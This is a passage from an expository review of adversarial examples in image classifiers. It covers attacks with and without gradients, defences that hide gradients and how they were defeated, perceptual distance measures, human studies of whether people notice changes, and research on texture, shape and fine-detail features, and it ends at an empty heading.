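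Universal perturbations alter every pixel, using the same pattern for every photograph. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed in 2016 that one faint pattern could make a network mislabel most of the photographs they added it to, including ones not used to compute it. Their algorithm goes through a set of photographs, adds to the pattern whatever small change is needed to fool the network on each one, and clips the total to the budget. An attacker can therefore compute the pattern before seeing the photograph to be altered.

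### Attacks without the gradient

All the attacks described so far, except the one-pixel search, are white-box attacks, in which the attacker can run backpropagation through the network. A black-box attacker may only be able to submit images and see the network's outputs.

If the answers include probabilities, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making a small change to one pixel value at a time and measuring the effect on the probability. For the dog photograph, a full estimate takes 150,528 queries, and a hundred steps take about 15 million. Random search usually takes far fewer queries. Square Attack changes a randomly placed square of the image, keeps the change if it brings the network closer to a mistake, and tries again. If the system returns only a label, the attacker can start from a different picture that already gets the wrong label and move it towards the original in small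 steps, keeping only the steps that leave the label wrong.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) compares attacks on a network that Mądry's team had trained to resist them. The network labelled 87% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Square Attack, which does not use the gradient, reduced this to 53% with 5,000 queries per photograph. The strongest combination of attacks, most of which used the gradient, reduced it to 44%, so access to the inside of the network lowered accuracy by only about nine more percentage points.

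The other approach is to attack a different network and rely on transfer. The attacker sends images to the target system, records its answers and trains a substitute model to match them. White-box attacks on the substitute then often fool the target too, as Szegedy's perturbations fooled networks they were not computed on. A higher κ in the Carlini-Wagner attack helps, because a perturbation that fools the substitute by a wide margin is more likely to fool the target despite the differences between the two models.

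Transfer attacks are generally weaker than direct ones. Mądry and colleagues report that their best CIFAR-10 network was 46% accurate under direct (white-box) attacks and 64% accurate under transferred ones. Keeping a network's weights secret therefore protects it somewhat, but far from fully.

### Defences that hide the gradient

Since most attacks follow the gradient, a network can seem secure only because its gradient is useless. Defensive distillation, for example, trains a second network on the probabilities produced by a first one. During this training, it divides all the scores by a constant T, commonly 100, before applying softmax. Ordinary use omits the division. In the original tests, the success rate of attacks fell from about 95% to 0.5%.

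Carlini and Wagner found that the defence worked mostly by making numbers too small for the computer to store. The second network learns to produce scores about 100 times larger than usual, to make up for the division. If a network has two labels whose scores differ by 5, the wrong label gets a probability of about e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, and the gradient of the loss shrinks in proportion to it. If the scores differ by 500, the probability is e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive number that the usual 32-bit format can hold is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the gradient to zero and the attack leaves the image unchanged.

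The label, however, depends only on which score is highest. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change which one is highest, so the adversarial examples remained. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which works on the scores directly, succeeded on every image, with changes only slightly larger than those needed to fool an undefended network.

Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference whose designers claimed they could withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on what Athalye's team called obfuscated gradients. Thermometer encoding, for instance, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. The designers of this encoding built a special attack for it, and their network still classified 50% of CIFAR-10 photographs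 correctly when the attack could change each pixel by up to about 8 brightness steps.

Athalye and colleagues ran the network with the real encoding but computed the gradient as if a smooth ramp had replaced each jump from 0 to 1. The gradients were slightly wrong but good enough to guide the attack, which reduced accuracy to 0%. When the designers combined the encoding with adversarial training, they measured 80% accuracy, and the new attack reduced this to 30%. That is lower than adversarial training achieved without the encoding, probably because the designers had trained the combined network against a weak attack.

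Another defence randomly resized and padded each photograph, so that a gradient computed for one version was wrong for the next. Its designers had called an attack over many random versions computationally impossible, but averaging the gradient over a sample of versions cut accuracy from 32.8% to zero. Some defences also pass the image through so many repeated calculations that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. Of the seven defences that hid their gradients, Athalye and colleagues defeated six completely and one partially. The two that did not hide their gradients were both forms of adversarial training.

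Their paper lists five warning signs that a gradient may be misleading:

- A single step does better than many small ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
- The attack sometimes fails even with an unlimited budget, which would allow it to replace the photograph altogether.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient search missed.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

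Passing these checks proves little, though, because some defences hide their gradients without showing the listed signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) make this point in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, objecting that researchers had begun to treat the list as a conclusive test.

### Why one attack is not enough

Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no perturbation within the budget causes a mistake. Nobody can try every perturbation, so researchers count the images on which their attacks fail. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) explains that this gives only an upper bound, which a better attack could lower. A weak attack makes a defence look more robust than it is, and the defence's designers have little incentive to find a stronger attack.

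Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to take these choices away from them. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts a photograph as safe only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that begin with large steps, halve them when progress slows, and then resume from the best point so far. One version uses the ordinary loss. The other uses a ratio:

−(z_y − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃),

where z_y is the score of the correct label, z_other is the highest score among the wrong labels, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the first label is correct, the ratio is −2/4, or −0.5. Multiplying the scores by 100 gives −200/400, which is the same, so a network can't hide its gradient from this version by inflating its scores. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses into another label, and the fourth is Square Attack.

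They tried it on 49 networks without random components, taken from recent papers. All but one had lower robust accuracy in this test than the papers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. The table shows four of the CIFAR-10 results, for the network from Mądry's team and for defences published in 2020 by teams led by Pang, Chan and Xiao. Each entry is the share of photographs that the network still labelled correctly, with a budget of about 8 brightness steps.

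| Defence | PGD, ordinary loss | PGD, ratio loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 45% | 44% | 45% | 53% | 44% | 47% |
| Pang's team | 89% | 0% | 0% | 36% | 0% | 31% |
| Chan's team | 2% | 1% | 58% | 71% | 0.3% | 16% |
| Xiao's team | 40% | 32% | 79% | 20% | 19% | 52% |

The second network had no robust accuracy, but it would have looked excellent if tested only with PGD on the ordinary loss. FAB never succeeded on the last network, which got 79% right without any attack. Square Attack beat all the gradient-based attacks on that network, which is one of the warning signs above. In the first row, three years of better attacks lowered the network's score by only three points, which supports the claim that Mądry and colleagues made for PGD, at least on their own network.

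### What researchers use now

Testing is still based on methods from 2014 to 2020. Each step of PGD is a small version of the fast gradient sign method. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes accuracy under PGD as a standard measure to report, but warns that this accuracy depends heavily on the attack's settings. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of hardened networks.

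Researchers also still search for the smallest successful change, although newer algorithms have largely replaced Carlini and Wagner's. RobustBench ranks networks at one fixed budget, but a network that leads at a small budget can fall behind at a larger one. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) address this weakness in *Adversarial Frontiers* by finding the smallest successful change for each photograph, which gives a network's accuracy at every budget. When they varied the L2 budget, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking.

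Scionis and colleagues also combined several smallest-change attacks into batteries and compared these with AutoAttack on 13 defences that they had not used to choose the attacks. The largest battery did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 under the L1 norm, on 12 under L2 and on 10 under L-infinity, where the margins were small. The comparison may slightly favour their method because they measured success against the best results from their own pool of attacks, and because they ran AutoAttack at about ten budgets and estimated its performance in between.

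AutoAttack can also miss perturbations when a network's gradients are misleading. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review with a testing tool, cites an attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. The attack works around a problem that the 2018 list did not cover. The loss compares the score of the correct label with that of a rival, and in some networks the gradient of one score is so much larger that it determines the direction of the whole search. The attack follows the gradient of each score separately for part of the search, which finds perturbations that the combined gradient misses.

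## Keeping the change hard to see

The attacks in the last section limit the Lp norm of a change, but people may still notice a change with a small norm. Suppose an attacker alters the photograph of the dog on the beach in one of two ways. The first moves every value up or down at random by 8 brightness steps. The second turns a 7 by 7 block of black pixels white, which changes 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 values by the full range. The L2 norm is about 12.2 for the first change, as in the earlier example of an 8-step change, and √147 ≈ 12.1 for the second.

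Engineers often use the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) instead. It is 10 × log₁₀(1/average squared change), in decibels, and a higher value means a smaller change. Both pictures have a PSNR of about 30 dB, but anyone would spot the white block at once and need a closer look to see the speckle.

L-infinity ranks these two pictures correctly, at 0.03 for the speckle and 1 for the block. It fails on other pairs because, like L2, it doesn't depend on how the changes are arranged. An attacker could raise every value by 8, which makes the photograph slightly brighter, or alternate broad bands of +8 and −8, which puts stripes across the sky. Both changes have the same norms as the speckle.

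Norms can also be large when people see almost no difference. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, discuss small photographs that look much the same after a slight shift and rotation. The L2 distance between the two versions is at least 15.8, about nine times what 8 steps of speckle would produce in an image of that size. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, gives a similar example in which a handwritten digit is closer in L2 distance to a different digit than to a noisy copy of itself.

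### What the eye misses

How well people see a pattern depends on how fine it is. They see light and dark stripes best at around 3 to 5 cycles per degree of visual angle, where a contrast below 1% can be enough to make the stripes visible. Their sensitivity falls steeply for finer stripes and reaches zero at roughly 50 cycles per degree. On an ordinary monitor viewed from 60 centimetres, one degree covers about 40 pixels, so one-pixel stripes have 20 cycles per degree, well past the peak, while five-pixel stripes have 4 cycles per degree, close to the peak. An attacker can therefore hide more in pixel-sized grain than in broader patterns. But if the viewer enlarges the picture fourfold, the one-pixel stripes drop to 5 cycles per degree and become much easier to see.

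Texture also hides changes, an effect called masking. A speckle of 8 steps shows up in a clear sky but tends to disappear in the dog's fur, which already has strong variation at a similar scale. Fine variation in colour is also harder to see than fine variation in brightness, which is why JPEG files commonly store colour at half the resolution of brightness.

Psychologists summarise such a limit as a just-noticeable difference, which is the smallest change that observers detect at some agreed rate, such as half the time. Observers may still detect a slightly smaller change on some trials.

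### Measures that try to follow the eye

The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares two pictures one small window at a time:

SSIM = [(2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂)] / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂)].

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average brightnesses of the two windows, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, and σ₁₂ is their covariance, which is high if the windows' brightnesses vary together. The constants prevent division by values near zero. Identical windows score 1.

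The speckle leaves the average brightness about the same, so the terms with μ cancel. It adds 8² = 64 to the variance and leaves the covariance at σ², the variance of the original window. With the usual c₂ of about 58.5, the score becomes

(2σ² + 58.5) / (2σ² + 64 + 58.5).

This is 0.51 in a smooth patch of sky with a standard deviation of 2 steps, and 0.98 in fur with a standard deviation of 40. SSIM therefore roughly reproduces masking, but it handles movement badly. Sharif's team found a score of only 0.36 between a picture of a horse and a slightly transformed copy. They also found a score of 0.89 between pictures of two different animals, higher than the 0.77 between one of those pictures and a noisy copy of itself.

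Colour-difference formulas start from coordinates designed so that equal distances look about equally different: L for lightness, a for red against green, and b for yellow against blue. The simplest formula is

ΔE = √(ΔL² + Δa² + Δb²).

A later formula, CIEDE2000, corrects this distance in regions of colour where it doesn't match what people see. Both formulas compare images one pixel at a time, so neither accounts for masking.

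LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares what happens inside a neural network. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, describe the calculation. A program runs both pictures through a classifier such as AlexNet and records the activations (the outputs of the units) in several layers. At each position in a layer, it scales the list of activations to length 1, and it then divides by the square root of the number of positions so that large layers don't dominate. Joining all the results gives one long list, φ(x), and the distance is

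d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

The designers of LPIPS also fitted weights for the activations to human judgements. To collect the judgements, they showed people an image patch and two distorted copies and asked which copy was closer to the original. In a second task, people judged whether two patches were the same. People don't always agree on the closer copy. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, put human consistency at 83%. Because of such disagreement, Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, kept only the 12,227 cases in which everyone had chosen the same copy. L2, the plain distance, picked that copy 80% of the time, SSIM only 81%, and the AlexNet version of LPIPS 92%.

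### From a measure to an attack

An attacker can use one of these measures alongside an Lp limit or instead of it. Sharif's team used SSIM alongside an L-infinity limit of 0.1. They took ordinary PGD steps and adjusted the picture after each one to raise its SSIM with the original. In 2020, Zhao, Liu and Larson replaced the L2 term in the Carlini-Wagner attack with CIEDE2000. This lets the search make large changes to pixel values wherever people have trouble seeing the resulting colour change.

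Laidlaw and colleagues use LPIPS as the limit. One of their attacks maximises

(highest wrong score − correct score) − λ × max(0, d(x, x′) − ε).

The penalty is zero while the LPIPS distance is within ε, and grows steadily beyond it. If the search ends outside the limit, the program raises λ and tries again. Because the attack doesn't limit changes to individual pixels, it can combine slight recolouring, slight bending and noise.

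To check whether the limit matched what people see, the team showed viewers an original and an altered copy in random order, each for one second, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second in between. Viewers said whether the two were the same, giving about 14,000 answers on seven attacks at three strengths each. The average LPIPS distance for each attack and strength correlated at 0.94 with the share of "different" answers. This is good evidence that LPIPS can compare kinds of attack, including the two that LPIPS itself limits. It is weaker evidence about any single picture, because averaging removes most of the variation between pictures.

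### Three meanings of "imperceptible"

Researchers call a perturbation imperceptible when they mean any of three things:

- **Undetectable:** people can't tell the altered picture from the original, even when they look for a difference.
- **Unremarkable:** people may notice grain or odd colour but dismiss it as ordinary noise or compression.
- **Category-preserving:** people still say that the picture shows a dog.

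The white block leaves the category unchanged but fails the other two tests. Heavy speckle might pass for noise from a poor camera, though nobody would mistake the speckled image for the original.

How well the change must be hidden depends on its purpose. To show that a network makes a mistake, the picture only has to still look like a dog to people. An attacker who has to get a picture past a human inspector also needs the change to be unremarkable. Showing that a network responds to something people can't see requires an undetectable change, though a forced-choice test might still show that the change sways people's answers.

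### Do people still see the same object?

Sharif and colleagues tested the category with 399 people, who labelled either original pictures, pictures altered to fool only a network, or pictures altered to fool people as well. The L0 test used handwritten digits, and a team member edited the pictures meant to fool people by hand, changing about 4.5% of the pixels. The other tests used small photographs from CIFAR-10. The table shows how often people gave the correct label.

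| Norm and limit | Original | Altered to fool a network | Altered to fool both |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, under 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A few well-placed strokes can turn one digit into another, so a small L0 norm guarantees very little. The other two rows are weaker evidence against the norms than they look, because their limits were loose. An L2 size of 6 in such a small photograph means a typical change of about 28 brightness steps per value, and tests of hardened networks on these photographs commonly use an L2 limit of 0.5. The L-infinity limit of 0.1 is about three times the common 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that lower limits might make it impossible to fool people, and that their experiment can't show whether anyone noticed the changes, since participants only gave labels.

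### Can people detect the change?

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people whether photographs of birds, at 224 by 224 pixels, had been perturbed. People said yes more than 80% of the time at 8/255 and more than half the time at 4/255. They nearly always missed the smallest changes. By this test, the budget researchers use most often is large enough to be detected. The task made detection easier than it would be in everyday life, because participants had seen examples of perturbed pictures and saw each photograph in all five versions, from clean to 8/255, which they could compare from memory.

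Other experiments give much lower rates. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people looked for perturbations in a mixture of clean and altered pictures. They flagged 42% of the altered ones at a budget of 16 steps and 27% at 8. Part of the difference may come from the attack used. In a second test, the researchers showed people 40 pictures made by four attacks, all with a budget of 16, and asked them to choose the 20 most perturbed. People chose 84% of the pictures from an attack called AnyAttack and about 30% from each of the two least visible attacks. Attacks with the same budget can therefore differ greatly in visibility. But the test doesn't show how often people would notice any of these attacks, because all 40 pictures were perturbed and everyone had to choose half.

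A detection rate also means little without the rate of false alarms. People who flag 27% of altered pictures can't tell the two kinds apart if they also flag 27% of clean ones, but they can often see something if they flag only 5% of clean ones. Laidlaw's viewers called 4.1% of identical pairs different, and in *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026), 7.4% of the ratings of unaltered faces were in the two grades for conspicuous changes.

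*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) tests perturbations meant to stop image generators from learning a person's face. When the perturbation was limited to 4/255, participants picked out the perturbed face no more often than chance, though many noticed a larger perturbation. This supports the claim that the smaller change is undetectable but doesn't prove it, because a small experiment can easily miss a weak ability to detect the change.

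### Do people think anything is wrong?

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) deals with this problem by reversing the usual statistical test. It requires evidence that the difference is smaller than a stated tolerance, rather than treating a failure to find a difference as proof that there is none. The 346 participants rated single pictures from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), and the tolerance was 0.2 points. The study tested six attacks without Lp limits. Three change colours, and three use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise.

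| Attack | Real pictures | Altered pictures | Success against the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv (colour) | 0.92 | −1.06 | 14% |
| cAdv (colour) | 0.92 | −1.67 | 31% |
| Natural Color Fool (colour) | 1.03 | −1.69 | 92% |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 1.00 | −1.39 | 45% |
| AdvPP (diffusion) | 0.59 | −0.52 | 8% |
| ACA (diffusion) | 0.72 | −1.16 | 43% |

Every gap is more than five times the tolerance. The attack that fooled the network most often was also the most obvious to people, and the least obvious one rarely fooled it. Real pictures also got lower ratings when people saw them among AdvPP's and ACA's pictures, so subtle alterations seem to have made people suspicious of the real ones too. The target network had been hardened against small perturbations, so the attacks may have had to make larger changes than they would against other networks.

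These people never saw an altered picture next to its original, so the test measured whether a picture looks tampered with. ACA's pictures in particular only vaguely resemble the originals, so anyone comparing the two would notice the change, but someone who saw only the new picture might not.

Measured visibility also depends on which answers people can choose. *IAP* (2025) describes an attack that changes only a patch of the picture and chooses the patch's position and contents to make it hard to see. Twenty-eight people with a machine-learning background saw pairs of clean and altered pictures and could answer "left", "right", "both look clean" or "both look adversarial". They identified the altered picture 4.2% of the time, compared with 94.5% for a standard patch. Somebody forced to choose left or right would be correct half the time by guessing, so the 4.2% shows that people rarely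 thought anything was wrong. They might still have done better than chance if forced to pick a side.

### Using a network to judge what people see

Human experiments are slow, so many researchers report SSIM or LPIPS instead. Using LPIPS is partly circular because it measures visibility with a network's responses, and researchers study adversarial perturbations because networks respond to images differently from people.

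Ghildyal and Liu showed that the problem is real. In cases where everyone had agreed which of two copies was closer to the original, they perturbed that copy until the measure favoured the other one. With PGD changes of at most about 4 brightness steps, they reversed 78% of the correct choices made with the AlexNet version of LPIPS, compared with 54% for SSIM and 24% for L2. Altering a single pixel reversed 82% of the LPIPS choices. LPIPS agrees with people better than L2 does on ordinary distortions, but it is much easier to fool. (The team checked by eye that the changes were hard to see, and did not run a new experiment with observers.)

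These attacks make LPIPS overstate a change that people barely see. When LPIPS is used to certify that an attack is invisible, the risk is the opposite, because the search may find a change that people see easily but that has a small LPIPS distance. Ghildyal and Liu's experiment doesn't show how often that happens. The risk seems greatest in what Laidlaw and colleagues call a self-bounded attack, where the target network also supplies the LPIPS distance. If a visible change barely affects that network's internal responses, the distance stays small and the limit doesn't exclude the change.

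Measuring the distance with a different network helps, but the two networks may share weaknesses. Ghildyal and Liu computed perturbations against the version of LPIPS that uses the AlexNet network, then tested them on other measures. The strongest set reversed 43% of the correct choices made with the version of LPIPS that uses another network, VGG, and 12% of those made with L2.

Automatic measures also matched people's judgments poorly on Fazlija's pictures. A combined ranking from eight of them put Natural Color Fool first for quality, although people found its pictures the most obviously altered. When 15 measures were compared with people's ratings picture by picture, even the most consistent one rarely had a correlation above 0.3. GPT-4o, rating the same pictures, identified about 90% or more of the alterations from four of the attacks but only 29% of AdvPP's, which people also found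 hardest to spot. Rating all the pictures from one attack would cost about $5 with GPT-4o, while Fazlija and colleagues estimate a cost of about £215 with people.

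## Experiments on what networks look at

A change that people don't notice can alter a network's answer only if the network responds to something in the pixels that people don't use. The main candidates are surface texture, fine detail, and faint patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people. Researchers test these by altering one property of the images or the training set and measuring how the network's answers change.

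### A cat with elephant skin

In ordinary photographs an object's shape and texture go together, so a correct answer doesn't reveal which of them the network used. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, pulled them apart. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make the kind of mixed images described in the first section, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and four convolutional networks labelled all 1,280 images. Shape bias is then

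shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16), so all four preferred texture.

The score ignores answers that match neither category. A network that gave the shape answer for 90 images, the texture answer for 10 and neither for the other 1,180 would have a shape bias of 90%. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) points out this weakness but still uses the score, alongside measures of accuracy.

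The 2018 team also repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. Its shape bias was 81%, compared with 22% for the one trained on the original photographs. The preference for texture therefore came largely from the training pictures rather than the network's design.

Small patches are enough to classify much of ImageNet, so training on it does little to make a network learn whole outlines. A network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels still put the correct ImageNet label among its top five guesses 70% of the time. On the repainted pictures, a network of this kind did so only 10% of the time, even when trained on them.

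### Removing one feature at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that the cue-conflict test steered the networks towards texture and the people towards shape. The "textures" also contained colours and pieces of outline, and style transfer spread them over the whole picture, including the background. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons. A more basic objection is that a viewer may prefer the more conspicuous of two conflicting features without needing it in ordinary pictures.

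They instead suppressed one kind of feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 photographs in 16 categories. Cutting a photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces breaks up the overall outline, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up parts such as ears and wheels. A smoothing filter that largely spares edges weakens texture, and conversion to grey removes colour. Twenty people saw the pictures for 200 milliseconds each and chose from written category names. The table shows the share of each viewer's original accuracy that remained.

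| Viewer | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Weaker texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no built-in texture bias and rely mainly on local shape. The basic ResNet-50's performance collapsed under the finer shuffle even though each piece kept its texture, which is good evidence that the network used more than texture.

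But the columns are hard to compare because the treatments differed in strength. By the team's measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the finer shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A stronger texture filter might have done more damage. Comparing viewers within a column is safer. When texture was weakened, the basic ResNet-50 lost about ten times as much accuracy as people did. So the earlier contrast between people and this network still holds, though it is milder than the cue-conflict scores suggested.

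The two ResNet-50 rows have the same architecture, so the difference between them shows how much depends on training. However, the modern recipe changed several things at once, and some common training methods, such as blanking out part of a picture, resemble the shuffle. Part of the improvement may therefore come from training on similarly altered pictures.

Large models have moved much closer to people on the original test. Wolff and colleagues list scores for three models from 2022 and 2023: ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion weights; OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP; and Imagen, an image generator that other researchers adapted to classify pictures. Error consistency is the κ from the first section, averaged here over many kinds of distorted picture.

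| Viewer | Shape bias | Error consistency with people | Accuracy on distorted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 0.43 | 72% |
| ViT-22B | 87% | 0.26 | 80% |
| OpenCLIP | 60% | 0.28 | 78% |
| Imagen | 99% | 0.31 | 71% |

The best-scoring models therefore no longer tend to have a strong texture bias. But ViT-22B, which has a much higher shape bias than OpenCLIP, shares slightly fewer errors with people, so a model can rely on shape and still make mistakes that people don't.

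These models differ in size, data and design, so it is hard to say what raised their shape bias. Chang Ortega and colleagues kept all three fixed and varied only the training goal, from just labeling pictures to just modeling which pictures are likely to occur. Shape bias rose steadily as the second goal got more weight, reaching nearly 70% in the best mixed networks. They argue that a texture can be enough to pick a label, whereas all the parts of a likely picture have to fit together.

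### Learning from labels that look wrong

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that networks also use patterns that, unlike texture, people can't see, and that most perturbations alter these patterns.

Their definitions are simplest with two classes, where the label y is +1 or −1. A feature f is any number computed from the picture, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It is useful if y × f(x) is above zero on average, which means that it tends to point to the correct label. It is robust if it stays useful when an attacker picks the worst perturbation within the budget for every picture:

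average of [ the minimum over δ of y × f(x + δ) ] > 0.

Suppose a measure of furriness has an average of 0.6 and an attacker can lower it by 0.1. The measure is robust because its average stays positive, at 0.5. A faint pattern with an average of 0.4 is also useful, but if the attacker can lower it by 1, its average falls to −0.6 and it points to the wrong label. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both features.

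The team tested whether real photographs contain such patterns with an experiment that sounds as if it should fail:

1. Train an ordinary network on a standard collection such as CIFAR-10.
2. Take a training photograph, say of a dog, and choose a different class, say "cat".
3. Compute a small perturbation that makes the network answer "cat".
4. Store the perturbed photograph with the label "cat". To a person it is a dog with the wrong label.
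5. Do this for the whole training set, and train a new network on the result.
6. Test the new network on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

In one version, the program chose each new class at random. In the other, it followed a fixed rule, such as always changing dogs to cats. The table shows accuracy on the ordinary test photographs.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
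|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule gave a lower accuracy, 43.7%, but this result is more striking. Guessing would get 10% on CIFAR-10, and a network that learned only from what a person could see in that training set would call ordinary dogs cats. The new network must therefore have learned "cat" largely from the perturbations, and whatever it learned there must also occur in ordinary photographs of cats.

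### The replies

The experiment counts against the idea that perturbations exploit only accidents of one network's training. An accidental pattern would not help a new network label new photographs. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical analysis, also concludes that the features are useful for prediction even if people cannot recognise them, perhaps because human eyesight isn't sharp enough.

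It also offers an explanation of transfer. Two networks trained on similar photographs will tend to find the same useful patterns, so a perturbation that alters those patterns should fool both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on relabelled pictures made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's perturbations. With only five architectures, this is suggestive at best.

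Not every perturbation works this way. In one of the published replies, Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but not others. When he used them for relabelling, a new network could not learn a good classifier from them, so some adversarial examples are simply errors of one network. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that useful, fragile features are one sufficient cause of adversarial examples.

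Gabriel Goh raised two other problems. One is leakage, where a perturbation towards "cat" might add a trace of a robust feature, such as a slightly cat-like contour. He found that leakage could account for a small part of the accuracy with random labels. It is less likely to explain the accuracy with the fixed rule, where the robust features of the original dog point to the wrong class.

His other objection concerns the definition. If a meaningless number that an attacker can easily change is added to a robust feature such as furriness, the sum is still useful but no longer robust. It therefore meets the definition, even though the fragile part contains no information. Ilyas and colleagues agree that their definition allows this. They reply that such features can't explain the experiment's result, because perturbations that changed only the meaningless part would have taught the new network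 nothing about real cats.

Every label in the new training set is also the first network's output for the perturbed picture, so the second network may partly be learning to copy the first. Copying would still have to work through patterns that occur in ordinary photographs, but it makes those patterns harder to identify. The experiment also didn't test whether people are completely insensitive to the patterns, which would require showing people perturbed pictures.

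### Coarse and fine detail

The invisible patterns may be very fine. Any picture can be written as a sum of stripe patterns, and a pattern's spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the picture. Blurring removes the high frequencies and keeps the low ones.

Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, measured which frequencies viewers depend on by adding noise to one band at a time. If noise in a band makes objects unrecognisable, the viewer was probably relying on that band. They tested 14 people and 76 networks on 1,100 grey, low-contrast photographs. Each of the seven bands was one octave wide, so its upper limit was twice its lower limit. For each band, they found how much noise cut accuracy to 50%, then fitted a bell curve to the results.

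The curve for people was 1.0 octave wide, about the same as in earlier studies of letters and simple stripes. The networks' curves ranged from 2.3 octaves to almost 6. A one-octave band centred on 40 cycles per picture runs from about 28 to 57 cycles, while a three-octave band with the same centre runs from about 14 to 113. A pattern of 113 cycles is about the finest that a picture 224 pixels wide can hold. Noise at either end of the wider band would confuse the network but not people.

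Wolff and colleagues removed high frequencies instead of masking them, by blurring the pictures with a Gaussian filter 2.5 pixels wide before giving them to OpenCLIP. They compared its answers with those of people who had seen the sharp versions for 200 milliseconds. Without retraining, the model's shape bias rose from 60% to 96% and its error consistency with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37. Its accuracy fell from 78% to 72%, the same as people's. The team argues that the blur imitates what the eye and early visual system pass on in such a short glance.

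This also gives a simpler explanation of Imagen's human-like scores than researchers' earlier suggestion that learning to generate pictures made its vision more human-like. Imagen shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels. When Wolff and colleagues shrank OpenCLIP's input in the same way, its error consistency reached 0.35, higher than Imagen's 0.31.

Both studies suggest that networks use fine detail that people do not, but they seem to disagree about which detail people use. In Subramanian's task, the band that matters to people typically lies at 28 to 56 cycles per picture. The 2.5-pixel blur that makes OpenCLIP most human-like leaves only about 15% of the contrast at 28 cycles and less than 0.1% at 56, so it removes most of the detail that people seemed to need. Viewing time may explain some of this, since Subramanian's participants could look for as long as they liked. Subramanian and colleagues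 also note that masking and filtering give different results in people. I'm inclined to trust the comparison between people and networks within each study more than either estimate of the human band.

A network that prefers shape may still rely on fine detail, since sharp outlines contain plenty of it. The ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on repainted pictures handled almost every distortion better than the ordinary one, but it handled blur worse. Xu and colleagues found that people often outperformed the models on heavily blurred pictures.

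### How well each property predicts vulnerability

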